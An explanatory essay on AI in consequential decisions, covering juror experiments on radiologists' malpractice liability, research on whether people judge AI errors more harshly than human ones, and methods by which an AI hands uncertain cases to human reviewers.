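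Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants acted as jurors and judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case involving a brain bleed, about half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it, although the radiologist had made the same mistake. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

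This seems unfair to doctors, because jurors in a lawsuit see only the alert that turned out to be right. Epic's sepsis model was wrong about seven out of every eight patients it flagged. A doctor who overrides most of its alerts is using it sensibly, but she could be sued over the one she wrongly overrides. She can avoid that risk by obeying every alert, which wastes time and leads to needless tests, or by not using the AI.

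The way a radiologist works with the AI also affects whether people side with the patient in a malpractice case. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Reading every scan twice takes longer, so a hospital that wants this protection may have to give up some of the savings it wanted from AI.

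Real juries hear witnesses and argue with each other, while these participants read a short scenario and answered alone. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also note that court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability in some legal systems. The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best. But the experiments consistently undermine the idea that doctors are legally safer if they ignore AI. A doctor made the final decision in every experiment, so the results can't show whom jurors would blame if the AI had decided alone.

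### Human error, testing and new rules

Defenders of AI can reply that people also make the same mistakes at once. For nearly half a century, doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. A 2005 review estimated that acting on the evidence available by 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain alone. Human judgement is also hard to inspect, and a patient can't audit her doctor any more than she can audit software.

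This is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI merely because it can repeat an error or can't be fully explained, since both are also true of doctors. It is a weaker answer to worries about how fast errors spread, because a faulty update can reach every copy of a program in an afternoon, whereas bad medical advice spreads over years and some doctors don't follow it.

Another reply is that testing can measure rare failures. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* independent test cases, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it makes fewer than one serious error in 100,000 decisions therefore takes about 300,000 test cases without a serious error. Software can read 300,000 old mammograms fairly quickly, which no radiologist could do, provided that someone knows which of the women turned out to have cancer.

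Such a test would address most of the worry about severe errors in familiar conditions. If independent testers published the results, outsiders would also not have to judge the system by one absurd mistake. But the cases have to be independent. If all 300,000 images come from the same model of scanner, they provide no evidence about whether the software works with a different one. The test would also miss any fault that none of its cases trigger.

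Companies can release software in stages to limit the damage from undiscovered faults. In the earlier example, a company that first ran the system on 1% of cases would risk about 10 errors at once instead of 1,000. This removes much of the objection to clustered errors, but only if the fault becomes apparent before the company extends the system to all cases.

Liability rules can change too. In 2024 the European Union agreed to treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. The rule applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Governments can also share losses that are too large for insurers. The United States did this for terrorism in 2002, after insurers stopped covering it following the attacks of 11 September 2001.

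New rules could remove the clinic's financial reason for refusing a safer AI. If the maker had to pay the €300,000 in claims, it could add €30 to the price of each decision, and competition would favour makers whose systems harm fewer people. But all the worries about how the AI fails would remain, because making a different company pay for an injury doesn't prevent it. And if the clinic paid nothing for the AI's mistakes, it would have less reason to look for them.

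## Whether people judge AI mistakes more harshly than human ones

Several experiments have found that people judge AI mistakes more harshly than human ones, but this double standard is smaller and less consistent than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. Suppose a bank wrongly turns down a mortgage application. If the customer would be just as angry with an employee as with a program, her reluctance to let AI decide is ordinary caution about mistakes. But if she would forgive only the employee, she is holding AI to a higher standard, and the bank could lose her by switching to software that makes mistakes no more often than its staff.

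### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test has a person and an AI make the same mistake with the same consequences, after participants have learned the same things about both. A study of AI mistakes alone can't show a double standard, because participants might lose just as much trust in a person who made the same mistake.

It also matters whether people are comparing the algorithm with themselves or with someone else. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people give too much weight to their own judgement and too little to advice from any source. Someone who rejects an algorithm's estimate in favour of her own may therefore be overrating herself rather than distrusting algorithms. A better test compares the algorithm with an equally accurate human adviser.

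People learn more from a mistake they didn't expect, so their prior beliefs affect how harshly they judge it. If a customer thinks that her bank's software errs once in 1,000 cases and its clerks once in 20, a wrong answer from the software should lower her opinion more than one from a clerk, because the software is probably worse than she thought, while she already expected clerks to make some mistakes.

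Finally, the test should measure how much trust the AI and the human each lose, as well as how much is left. Suppose 70% of patients would follow an AI's advice and 60% a nurse's, and that after the same mistake 50% would follow either. A researcher who questioned patients only after the mistake would find no difference, although the AI lost 20 points and the nurse 10. If the AI had started at 50% and both had lost 10 points, the researcher would find a 10-point gap and might wrongly attribute it to the mistake. So the experiment needs some participants who see no mistake.

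The 2015 experiments on student and airline forecasts did include such people, but the model's errors were smaller than the humans', so the errors weren't matched. Participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers nonetheless cite those experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

### The same error by a person and by an algorithm

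Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, compared reactions to human and algorithmic mistakes, keeping the error and its consequences the same. They analysed the answers of 709 people, each of whom read that either a person or an algorithm had wrongly rejected a man called John for a job or a mortgage. The mistake did John either mild or severe harm. Participants rated their reactions on scales from 1 to 5.

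| Average reaction | Algorithm erred | Person erred |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Negative feelings | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Improve the algorithm, or train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm, or fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |

Participants found the algorithm's error less acceptable than the recruiter's and forgave it less, but also blamed the algorithm less. The largest gap, in the last row, comes from the least fair comparison, because firing a recruiter takes away her income, while switching off a program does it no harm. Asking whether the recruiter should move to other work would have been a better match. The differences in acceptance and forgiveness are harder to explain away, but are only about a quarter of a point.

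Participants also weren't given quite the same information beforehand. Eight of the twelve story versions with an algorithm described how well it performed compared with humans, while the versions with a person had nothing similar. This probably didn't matter much, because participants reacted about the same whether they read that the algorithm was better than humans or only as good.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites other studies that also found milder moral reactions to algorithms. People were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, and reacted less negatively to a company whose algorithm had caused harm. A company that replaces staff with AI might therefore face less anger over a mistake but more pressure to get rid of whatever made it.

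### Whether the algorithm can learn

One reason to keep relying on someone who makes a mistake is that she may do better next time. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had got 80% of personality assessments right. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.99 for the psychologist and 4.62 for the algorithm. The gap was much wider for the perceived ability to learn from mistakes, which participants rated 5.77 for the psychologist and 4.48 for the algorithm.

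In another experiment, with 400 people, some participants saw the record improve from 60% correct in the first three months to 70% over the first six and 80% over the first year, while others saw only the 80% figure. Average trust in the algorithm was 5.00 among those who saw the improvement and 4.48 among those who didn't. Average trust in the psychologist was almost the same whether or not participants saw the improvement, at 4.97 and 4.96.

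This supports the idea that doubts about learning cause part of the gap, but the two records aren't equally good. If the number of assessments was the same each month, an algorithm that was right 60% of the time over three months and 70% over six must have been right 80% of the time in months four to six. To average 80% for the whole year, it must then have been right 90% of the time in the second half. The improving algorithm was therefore better by the end than one that had been right 80% of the time throughout. But participants didn't trust the improving psychologist more, as they should have if they had worked this out.

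Reich and colleagues say the belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes is often wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on the product and on how long one is willing to wait. Many models installed in hospitals don't change until the supplier sends an update, so a doctor who expects the same mistake tomorrow may well be right. Even an update may not fix the mistake, as Waymo found with freeway closures.

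### Whether one failure counts against other systems

People may also hold one algorithm's failure against another, unrelated algorithm. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies of this with 3,724 participants. In three of them, they took real news stories about faulty software and changed some copies so that a person had made the mistake. One story was about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to miscalculate in Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The other two stories produced gaps of about the same size, even though one group of participants had a background in technology.

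Everyone in these three studies read about a failure before rating the second algorithm or person, so some participants may already have expected more errors from algorithms. In a fourth study, the researchers told all 502 participants that 35% to 40% of such benefit calculations are inaccurate, and the gap remained, at 5.44 to 4.77. Participants also thought that algorithms resemble each other more than people do, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap.

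The stories suited software better than people. One version described a single "poorly trained" person whose calculations were pushing benefit claimants across Britain into hunger and debt. Readers may have thought this person too unusual to judge anyone else by.

Whether it is wrong to generalise from one AI system to another depends on the systems. Longoni and colleagues note that American agencies either build their own software or buy it from various contractors, so Kentucky's algorithm may have nothing in common with Arkansas's. There is more reason to generalise about chatbots, because different language models often give the same wrong answer.

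### Whether AI is the newcomer

People might also be harsher on AI because it is replacing an established way of doing things. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* by changing which method was the established one. In their first study, 594 people read about a college that tested either its human admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. Whichever was tested missed 16 of the 30. Participants then recommended either people or algorithms for future admissions. A second study, with 605 people, used the same design for a company that checks loudspeakers for faults.

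| Share who still recommended whichever had erred | Person erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, people established | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithms established | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, people established | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms established | 7% | 31% |

The double standard was very large when people were the established method. When algorithms were the established method, it disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. Participants who rejected the algorithm had read that it missed more than half of the failing students, but nobody had measured the error rate of the human they chose instead. They seem to have assumed that a person would do better.

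The reversal is less clear evidence of bias than it looks, because the established method came with real advantages. The researchers described it as ten years old, used by 85% of the field and essential to keeping the system running, and it's reasonable to hesitate before removing something an organisation depends on. In admissions, some of the double standard remained even when algorithms were the established method. Participants rated an algorithm's errors as more serious and worrying than a person's, at 4.91 versus 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 6.

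### Trust before and after a mistake

Before anyone has seen a mistake, people often prefer the algorithm. In the first of their six experiments, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound short of the truth. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. They could then change their guess, and the researchers calculated how far they moved:

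weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice (a weight of 0.45) when it came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way (0.30) when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who forecast regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Experts therefore may not be the first to accept a good AI.

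Participants in the weight experiment never saw the algorithm get anything wrong, so their preference doesn't rule out a double standard about mistakes. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) tested both people's overall preference and their reaction to a mistake. Participants made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as how long surgery would take, with advice from a person or a computer. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. Overall, participants didn't prefer human advice, but after the bad advice, they reduced their use of the computer's advice significantly more than their use of the person's. This is some of the best evidence for a double standard, because both advisers made the same mistake and the researchers could see how much people relied on each one beforehand. The study didn't use modern AI, though,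 and the forecasts put no real patients at risk.

Such a fall may happen because people compare the AI with a human, rather than because they expect machines to be perfect, which is the usual explanation. In two experiments described in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants turned against an AI when its error was larger than the one they expected from a human forecaster, not merely when it did worse than they had expected. Aversion also disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. If this explanation is right, many people are making the comparison that defenders of AI want them to make, but they may still get the answer wrong because they can overestimate the human.

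### Mistakes that anyone can see

The kind of mistake may matter more than who makes it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments. Participants avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a blatant mistake, but less so when the researchers had increased the participants' expertise. Blatant mistakes also put people off more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. This held for both a model that estimated quantities and a large language model that solved reasoning problems.

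In the same two experiments, participants avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This is evidence against a large double standard, but it does not rule out a small one. A further experiment repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and its findings suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the earlier study's result.

People could therefore abandon AI more often than humans without judging the same mistake more harshly. Suppose that 30% of users leave after a blatant mistake and 5% after a hidden one, whether the adviser is an AI or a human, and that each adviser makes one mistake per user. If half of the AI's mistakes are blatant but only a tenth of the human's are, the AI loses 17.5% of its users and the human loses 7.5%.

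But judging AI by the same standard as people may be too harsh. An economics paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do. When an AI fails at something people find easy, they conclude too readily that it is bad at everything, although its abilities are more uneven than a person's. In the paper's field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice, users judged the AI partly by how closely its answers resembled what they expected from a human, even when the answers were equally uninformative.

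### Averages across hundreds of results

Researchers have pooled studies like these in meta-analyses, which usually express each result as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). In Reich and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, average trust in the psychologist and the algorithm differed by 0.37 points and the standard deviation was about 1.07, so *d* was 0.37 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.35. In the meta-analyses below, *d* is positive if people favour AI and negative if they favour humans.

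*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) uses a formula to convert *d* into the probability that a randomly chosen rating of a human is higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI. That probability is 50% when *d* is 0, about 56% at −0.2 and about 64% at −0.5. Even at −0.5, many people rate the AI higher.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and didn't think the decision called for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50).

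The −0.50 doesn't measure prejudice, because it includes many tasks for which people thought AI was less capable, and it is sensible to prefer whoever seems better at the job if that impression is correct. Results also vary widely around the averages. After removing outliers, Qin and colleagues calculated that 80% of new studies in the favourable group would find a *d* between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a mild preference for humans even in that group.

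*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion (*d* = −0.21). Where the AI and the human performed equally well, the average was almost the same, at −0.23. This second figure is closer to algorithm aversion as defined earlier, since better human performance can't explain it. Li and colleagues found an average of −0.15 in 287 results from 119,358 people. The three meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

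They also pool all kinds of comparisons between AI and humans, including ones where neither had made a mistake. They are therefore better evidence about whether people prefer humans than about whether a mistake reduces trust more when an AI makes it.

Aversion has declined over time. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, the average was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published since 2020. Aversion has almost disappeared for judgements of competence and performance. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year, after adjusting for other differences between studies. If that continued, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. The reasons could include better AI and greater familiarity with it. Familiarity would fit the finding that people are more lenient towards an established method. But researchers also study different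 products now than they did in 2015, and no one has followed the same people throughout.

The trend also may not have continued after 2023, the date of the newest studies in the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. In the Ohio State University poll, Americans were less open to AI in their healthcare in 2026 than in 2024.

The decline is also an average over very different uses of AI, and people are still more reluctant to let AI act than to let it advise. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 lower when an AI carried out decisions with little or no human involvement than when it gave advice. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for highly autonomous AI and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, which was indistinguishable from zero.

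It is less clear whether people are more averse to AI in what they do or in what they say. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance in behaviour than in attitudes after adjusting for other factors. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. Their average was −0.14 for actual behaviour and −0.23 for other measures, but that difference could be due to chance, and only 21 of their 440 results came from field studies.

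### An experiment that could settle it

A large company could run a much better test with current AI. Suppose it randomly sends customers' billing questions to either an AI or an employee. Both will sometimes give wrong answers. Researchers could match errors that cost customers the same amount and are equally obvious, and then record whether each customer chooses the AI or an employee the next time. Customers who received correct answers would show how many people switch anyway. The double standard is then

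(share the AI loses after an error − share it loses anyway) − (share employees lose after an error − share they lose anyway).

This test needs many more people than most of the experiments above because it measures a difference between two differences, and each of the four shares is uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a double standard of *d* = 0.2, the researchers would need about 3,100 customers, half of whom had received a wrong answer. The company should also tell customers how accurate the AI and its employees have been, so that customers start with the same information about both.

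If customers left the AI more often than they left human agents only because it made more obvious errors, the company should work on those errors first. If they left it more often even when the errors were equally obvious, fixing the obvious errors wouldn't be enough.

But billing errors rarely put anyone in danger, and nobody can ethically give patients wrong advice to see how they react. A hospital could instead show doctors old scans whose outcomes are known, along with a wrong report, and tell some doctors that an AI wrote it and others that a colleague did. The doctors would then learn the actual outcome and choose whether to use the AI's or the colleague's report for the next scan. Both groups would see exactly the same error, but they would know that no patient's life depended on their choice.

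## How an AI can hand doubtful decisions to a person

An AI that makes mistakes can still be safe to use if its doubtful cases reach a person before they do any harm. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for human fallback with an imagined AI agent that gets 80% of cases right. The paper argues that before a company can decide whether to use the agent, it also has to know whether it can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and how much the extra review would cost.

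Researchers call handing doubtful cases to a person a reject option, because the software declines to answer them. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), this makes the software more accurate on the cases it keeps, and people still save time because they see only a small share of all cases.

### When a handover is worth its cost

The basic rule for handing over a case is much older than today's AI. Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters, and assigned a penalty to each kind of error and to each rejection, where the machine declines to identify a character. Chow (1970) described how errors fall as rejections rise.

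The same reasoning works for a handover to a person. Suppose the AI's answer has a probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *E*. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × *E*. If a person decides instead, someone has to pay the cost of the review, *R*, and the person may also be wrong, with probability *h*. It is therefore worth handing the case over when

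(1 − *p*) × *E* > *R* + *h* × *E*,

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *h* − *R*/*E*.

If an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the person is wrong 2% of the time, the AI should hand over every case in which its confidence is below 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93, or 93%. At 90% confidence, the expected cost of letting the AI decide is 10, compared with 7 for a handover. At 95% confidence, it is 5, so the AI should decide.

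A worse or more expensive reviewer lowers the threshold. It falls to 85% if the person is wrong 10% of the time, or to 78% if a review costs 20 instead of 5. A more serious error raises the threshold, but never above 98% in this example, because beyond that point the person is more likely than the AI to be wrong.

Chow's original version combines all the costs of a rejection into one number, *c*, measured as a share of the cost of an error. The machine declines to answer when the highest probability it assigns to any answer is at most 1 − *c*. In the example above, *c* is 0.07. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which *c* can differ from case to case. This is useful in a hospital, where a review at three in the morning may cost much more than one at noon.

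Different errors also need different costs. Suppose that missing a cancer on a mammogram costs 10,000, a radiologist's reading costs 5 and the radiologist misses 10% of cancers. To keep the sum short, ignore false alarms. If the probability of cancer is *q*, then

- clearing the scan without a radiologist has an expected cost of 10,000 × *q*;
- handing it over has an expected cost of 5 + 1,000 × *q*.

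The software should clear the scan only if *q* is below 5/9,000, or 1 in 1,800. Based on detection rates in the German screening study, about 1 in 150 women who attend has a cancer that radiologists can find. Software that is 99% confident a scan is normal should therefore hand it over, because a 1% chance of cancer is higher than average. The software is useful only if it can identify women whose risk is less than a tenth of the average.

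### A batch of 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases. It is 99% confident in 900 of them and 70% confident in the other 100, and both figures are accurate. It makes about 9 errors in the 900 cases and 30 in the other 100, for a total of 39. If it instead hands those 100 cases to a person who is wrong 2% of the time, that person makes about 2 errors, and the total falls to about 11.

Now suppose the AI wrongly gives high confidence to half of the hard cases, and these contain half of the 30 errors. The person sees only the other 50 hard cases and gets about 1 of them wrong. The total is 9 + 15 + 1 = 25 errors. The table uses the same costs as before, 100 for an error and 5 for a review.

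| Who decides | Reviews | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 0 | 39 | 3,900 |
| Person decides every case | 1,000 | 20 | 7,000 |
| AI hands over all 100 hard cases | 100 | 11 | 1,600 |
| AI hands over only 50 of them | 50 | 25 | 2,750 |

When the AI's confidence is accurate, the AI and the person together make fewer errors than either would alone, and the person reviews only a tenth as many cases as they would without the AI. When the AI is overconfident about half of the hard cases, the two together make more errors than the person alone. The AI is equally accurate in both situations, and only its calibration differs. In the second, it gives 99% confidence to 950 cases but gets only 97.5% of them right.

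This would be hard to notice. Someone who checked 100 of the confident cases at random would expect 1 error if the calibration were good and between 2 and 3 if it were bad. They would have to check about 400 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Some calibration problems are easier to fix. Suppose the AI reports 99.9% confidence on the easy cases and 95% on the hard ones, but still gets 99% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones right. With a threshold of 93%, it hands over nothing, and all 39 errors remain. But anyone with a record of the outcomes can see that the AI is right in only 70% of the cases it rates at 95%, and can correct the figure or raise the threshold. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a threshold can work even if the confidence figures are wrong, as long as they rank the cases correctly.

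This doesn't help with the 50 hidden cases. The company could relabel the whole confident group as 97.5%, which would be more accurate, but it would still need a better confidence signal to tell the 50 hard cases from the 900 easy ones.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the related point that the software only needs to determine which side of the threshold a case is on. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%, but an error in confidence does harm when it moves a case across the threshold.

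*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually lack in real problems. When the estimated probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and handovers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) therefore proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. For example, if a program is overconfident only when it reports an X-ray as normal, the hospital could require more confidence for that answer alone.

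### Unclear cases and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an AI to hand a case to a person. The case may be ambiguous, as when two patients have nearly identical X-rays but only one is ill. More training data won't necessarily help, because the X-rays may not contain the information that separates the two patients. Or the case may be novel, meaning very different from anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the world has changed.

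A single confidence score may catch ambiguous cases but miss novel ones. Software trained on adult X-rays might classify a child's with high confidence because it was never trained to give such images a low score. Designers can add a separate filter, even to an existing program, that measures how closely each case resembles the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a person before the main program processes them. But the filter doesn't use the program's answer, so it does little to catch ambiguous cases, which may closely resemble the training data.

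Stricter thresholds don't always help either. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases the program keeps if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. Suppose a program is right in 96% of the cases where its confidence is between 90% and 95%, but in only 94% of those above 95%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% hands the more accurate group to a person, and the program's accuracy on the cases it keeps falls to 94%.

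Changes over time can cause this problem. In a test on film ratings, Doku measured confidence by the number of past observations and split the data by date. As the confidence threshold rose, accuracy fell as often as it did when cases were dropped at random. By this measure, the system would have high confidence in its predictions for a customer who rated 500 films years ago, but her taste may have changed since. Confidence measures that accounted for recent activity, or for disagreement between models, did better but didn't remove the problem.

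Film recommendations are harmless, but software that makes dangerous decisions could go wrong in the same way. A car's software could be most confident on a freeway it has driven thousands of times, even on the day the road is closed. Doku advises checking on separate data, before using a threshold, that accuracy rises with confidence.

### Learning where the person does better

The 93% threshold rests on the assumption that the person is equally good at every case. Suppose the AI is 80% confident in its reading of an X-ray that a radiologist would have only a 70% chance of reading correctly. Under the threshold, the AI hands the X-ray to the radiologist, which makes the decision worse. On another X-ray, the AI is 94% confident and the radiologist would certainly be right. The AI keeps this one, although a review would reduce the expected cost of error by 6 and cost only 5.

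"Learning to defer" is a way to train software to take the person's strengths into account. David Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag worked out a training method that, in theory, leads to the best possible division of the cases. If reviews are free, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the quantity that the training should make as small as possible on average:

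(1 − *r*) × [AI wrong] + *r* × [person wrong].

Here *r* is 1 if the software hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts only the errors of whoever decides the case.

This quantity jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to train on directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth one that leads to the same best rule. For example, a program that sorts images into ten categories gets an eleventh output, which stands for "hand over". Training strengthens the output for the correct category on every example, and also strengthens the eleventh output if the person got that example right. In use, the program hands over any image for which the eleventh output is the strongest.

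The method is trained on the person's answers to many cases, which are expensive to collect. With several experts, the standard procedure is to ask every expert about every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to ask at most one expert about each case, which matched the accuracy of the standard procedure with less than 40% of the queries. Even so, a hospital that hires a new radiologist may have to collect answers from her before the software can learn which cases to send her.

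A person's performance can also depend on what information she has. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let the system choose both the expert and any extra information to buy for that expert. It picks the combination with the lowest expected error cost plus fees. Suppose an error costs 100 and there are three options:

- a junior doctor alone is wrong 10% of the time and costs 5, for a total of 15;
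- the same doctor with the patient's earlier scans is wrong 3% of the time and costs 7, for a total of 10;
- a senior doctor alone is wrong 4% of the time and costs 12, for a total of 16.

The junior doctor with the earlier scans is the best choice, although the senior doctor is better when neither has them.

### When the expert gets tired

Most work on learning to defer treats the person's skill as fixed, but people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a system that also takes account of the time and whether the person got recent handovers right. When the person's accuracy drops, the system hands over fewer cases.

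The researchers tested the new system on everyday photographs with simulated people, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system got 93.7% of images right, compared with 90.4% for ordinary learning to defer. The gains for the other two were about 2 points and 1 point. The gains were similar when the researchers used the annotators' real answers instead, but each person had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The system also did better on chest X-rays, though with a simulated radiologist whose changes in accuracy the researchers had deliberately exaggerated.

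Most of the improvement came from learning when the person usually gets worse, and removing feedback on the person's recent answers lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A real radiologist who slept badly won't follow last month's pattern, so feedback matters more in that case. But the system can check her accuracy only on cases it hands over. If it stops handing them over because she is tired, it may not detect that she has recovered.

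Letting the AI decide more of the cases it is unsure about is also a slightly odd remedy when a doctor is tired. If the case can wait, a rested colleague might be a better choice. Mou and colleagues warn that their approach can reduce human oversight when the AI is wrong, and that employers could use the records of each person's accuracy to monitor staff. They want experts to be able to override the system.

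### Learning from every handover

In the simplest kind of fallback, a person corrects the AI on one case and it makes the same mistake on the next. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CARE, which is designed to use each human answer to improve later decisions. CARE works with any AI that makes yes-or-no decisions with a confidence figure for each, and it has four steps.

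1. CARE corrects the AI's output. From earlier human answers, a statistical model learns where the AI tends to go wrong, and adjusts both its answer and its confidence. The model also applies each correction to similar cases. If the AI misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, CARE becomes more careful about similar junctions.
2. It calibrates a threshold. The user chooses a limit for the share of wrong final decisions, such as 5%. CARE looks at how confident the corrected AI was in past cases that it got wrong, and sets the threshold high enough to respect the limit. The past cases that people answered are not a random sample, so CARE weights them to compensate.
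3. It escalates the case to a person if the corrected confidence isn't above the threshold. The design also allows CARE to hand over a case because the answer would teach it a lot.
4. The person's answer becomes the final decision, and CARE learns from it. This changes the corrections, so the old threshold may no longer be safe and CARE has to calibrate it again.

The last step is the difficult one, because a company that regularly improves its AI can easily keep using a threshold it tested on an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, CARE keeps the error rate within the limit at every point in time. In their experiments, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods they compared it with.

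The tests of CARE covered hate speech, workplace hazards, instructions to robots and driving. In the driving test, CARE had to predict whether a car would come within a second of a collision, using a simulation that takes little computing power. It judged recorded scenes rather than controlling a car, which would leave a person far less time to answer. The table compares CARE with a standard method that calibrates a threshold but never corrects the AI.

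| Limit on errors | CARE's actual errors | Handed over by CARE | Handed over by the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 12.4% | 31.7% |
| 7.5% | 6.1% | 18.1% | 41.6% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 37.7% | 70.5% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 74.6% | 100% |

Lowering the limit from 10% to 5% adds about 14 handovers per 100 cases, but lowering it from 3% to 1% adds 37. In a service with 1,000 cases a day, people would have to answer 266 of them at the 5% limit and 746 at the 1% limit. If each took ten minutes, that would be about 44 hours of work a day at the 5% limit and 124 at the 1% limit.

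CARE also handed over fewer driving scenes as it learned. At the 5% limit, the share fell from 43.8% of the first 1,000 scenes to 25.6% of the last 1,000. The corrected AI's own error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.6%.

The comparison somewhat favours CARE. The standard method in the table starts by asking for human answers to 20% of all cases, and these count towards its total. When it started with 10%, it needed human answers for 44.2% of cases at the 5% limit instead of 50.3%. That reduces CARE's saving from 47% to 40%, which is still large.

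A more serious problem is that CARE assumes the person is always right. None of its tests included a human reviewer who could make a mistake. The "human" answers were the datasets' own labels or, in the driving test, the result of a more detailed simulation, so every case that CARE handed over counted as correct.

As the table shows, the person can make few mistakes before the total error rate exceeds the limit. At the 5% limit, CARE had an error rate of 4.36% and handed over 26.6% of the scenes, so the total would exceed 5% if the person got more than about 2.4% of those scenes wrong. At the 1% limit, the person could get only about 0.4% wrong. A stricter limit therefore requires the person to answer more often and more accurately. The real margin is probably even smaller, because CARE would also learn from the wrong answers.

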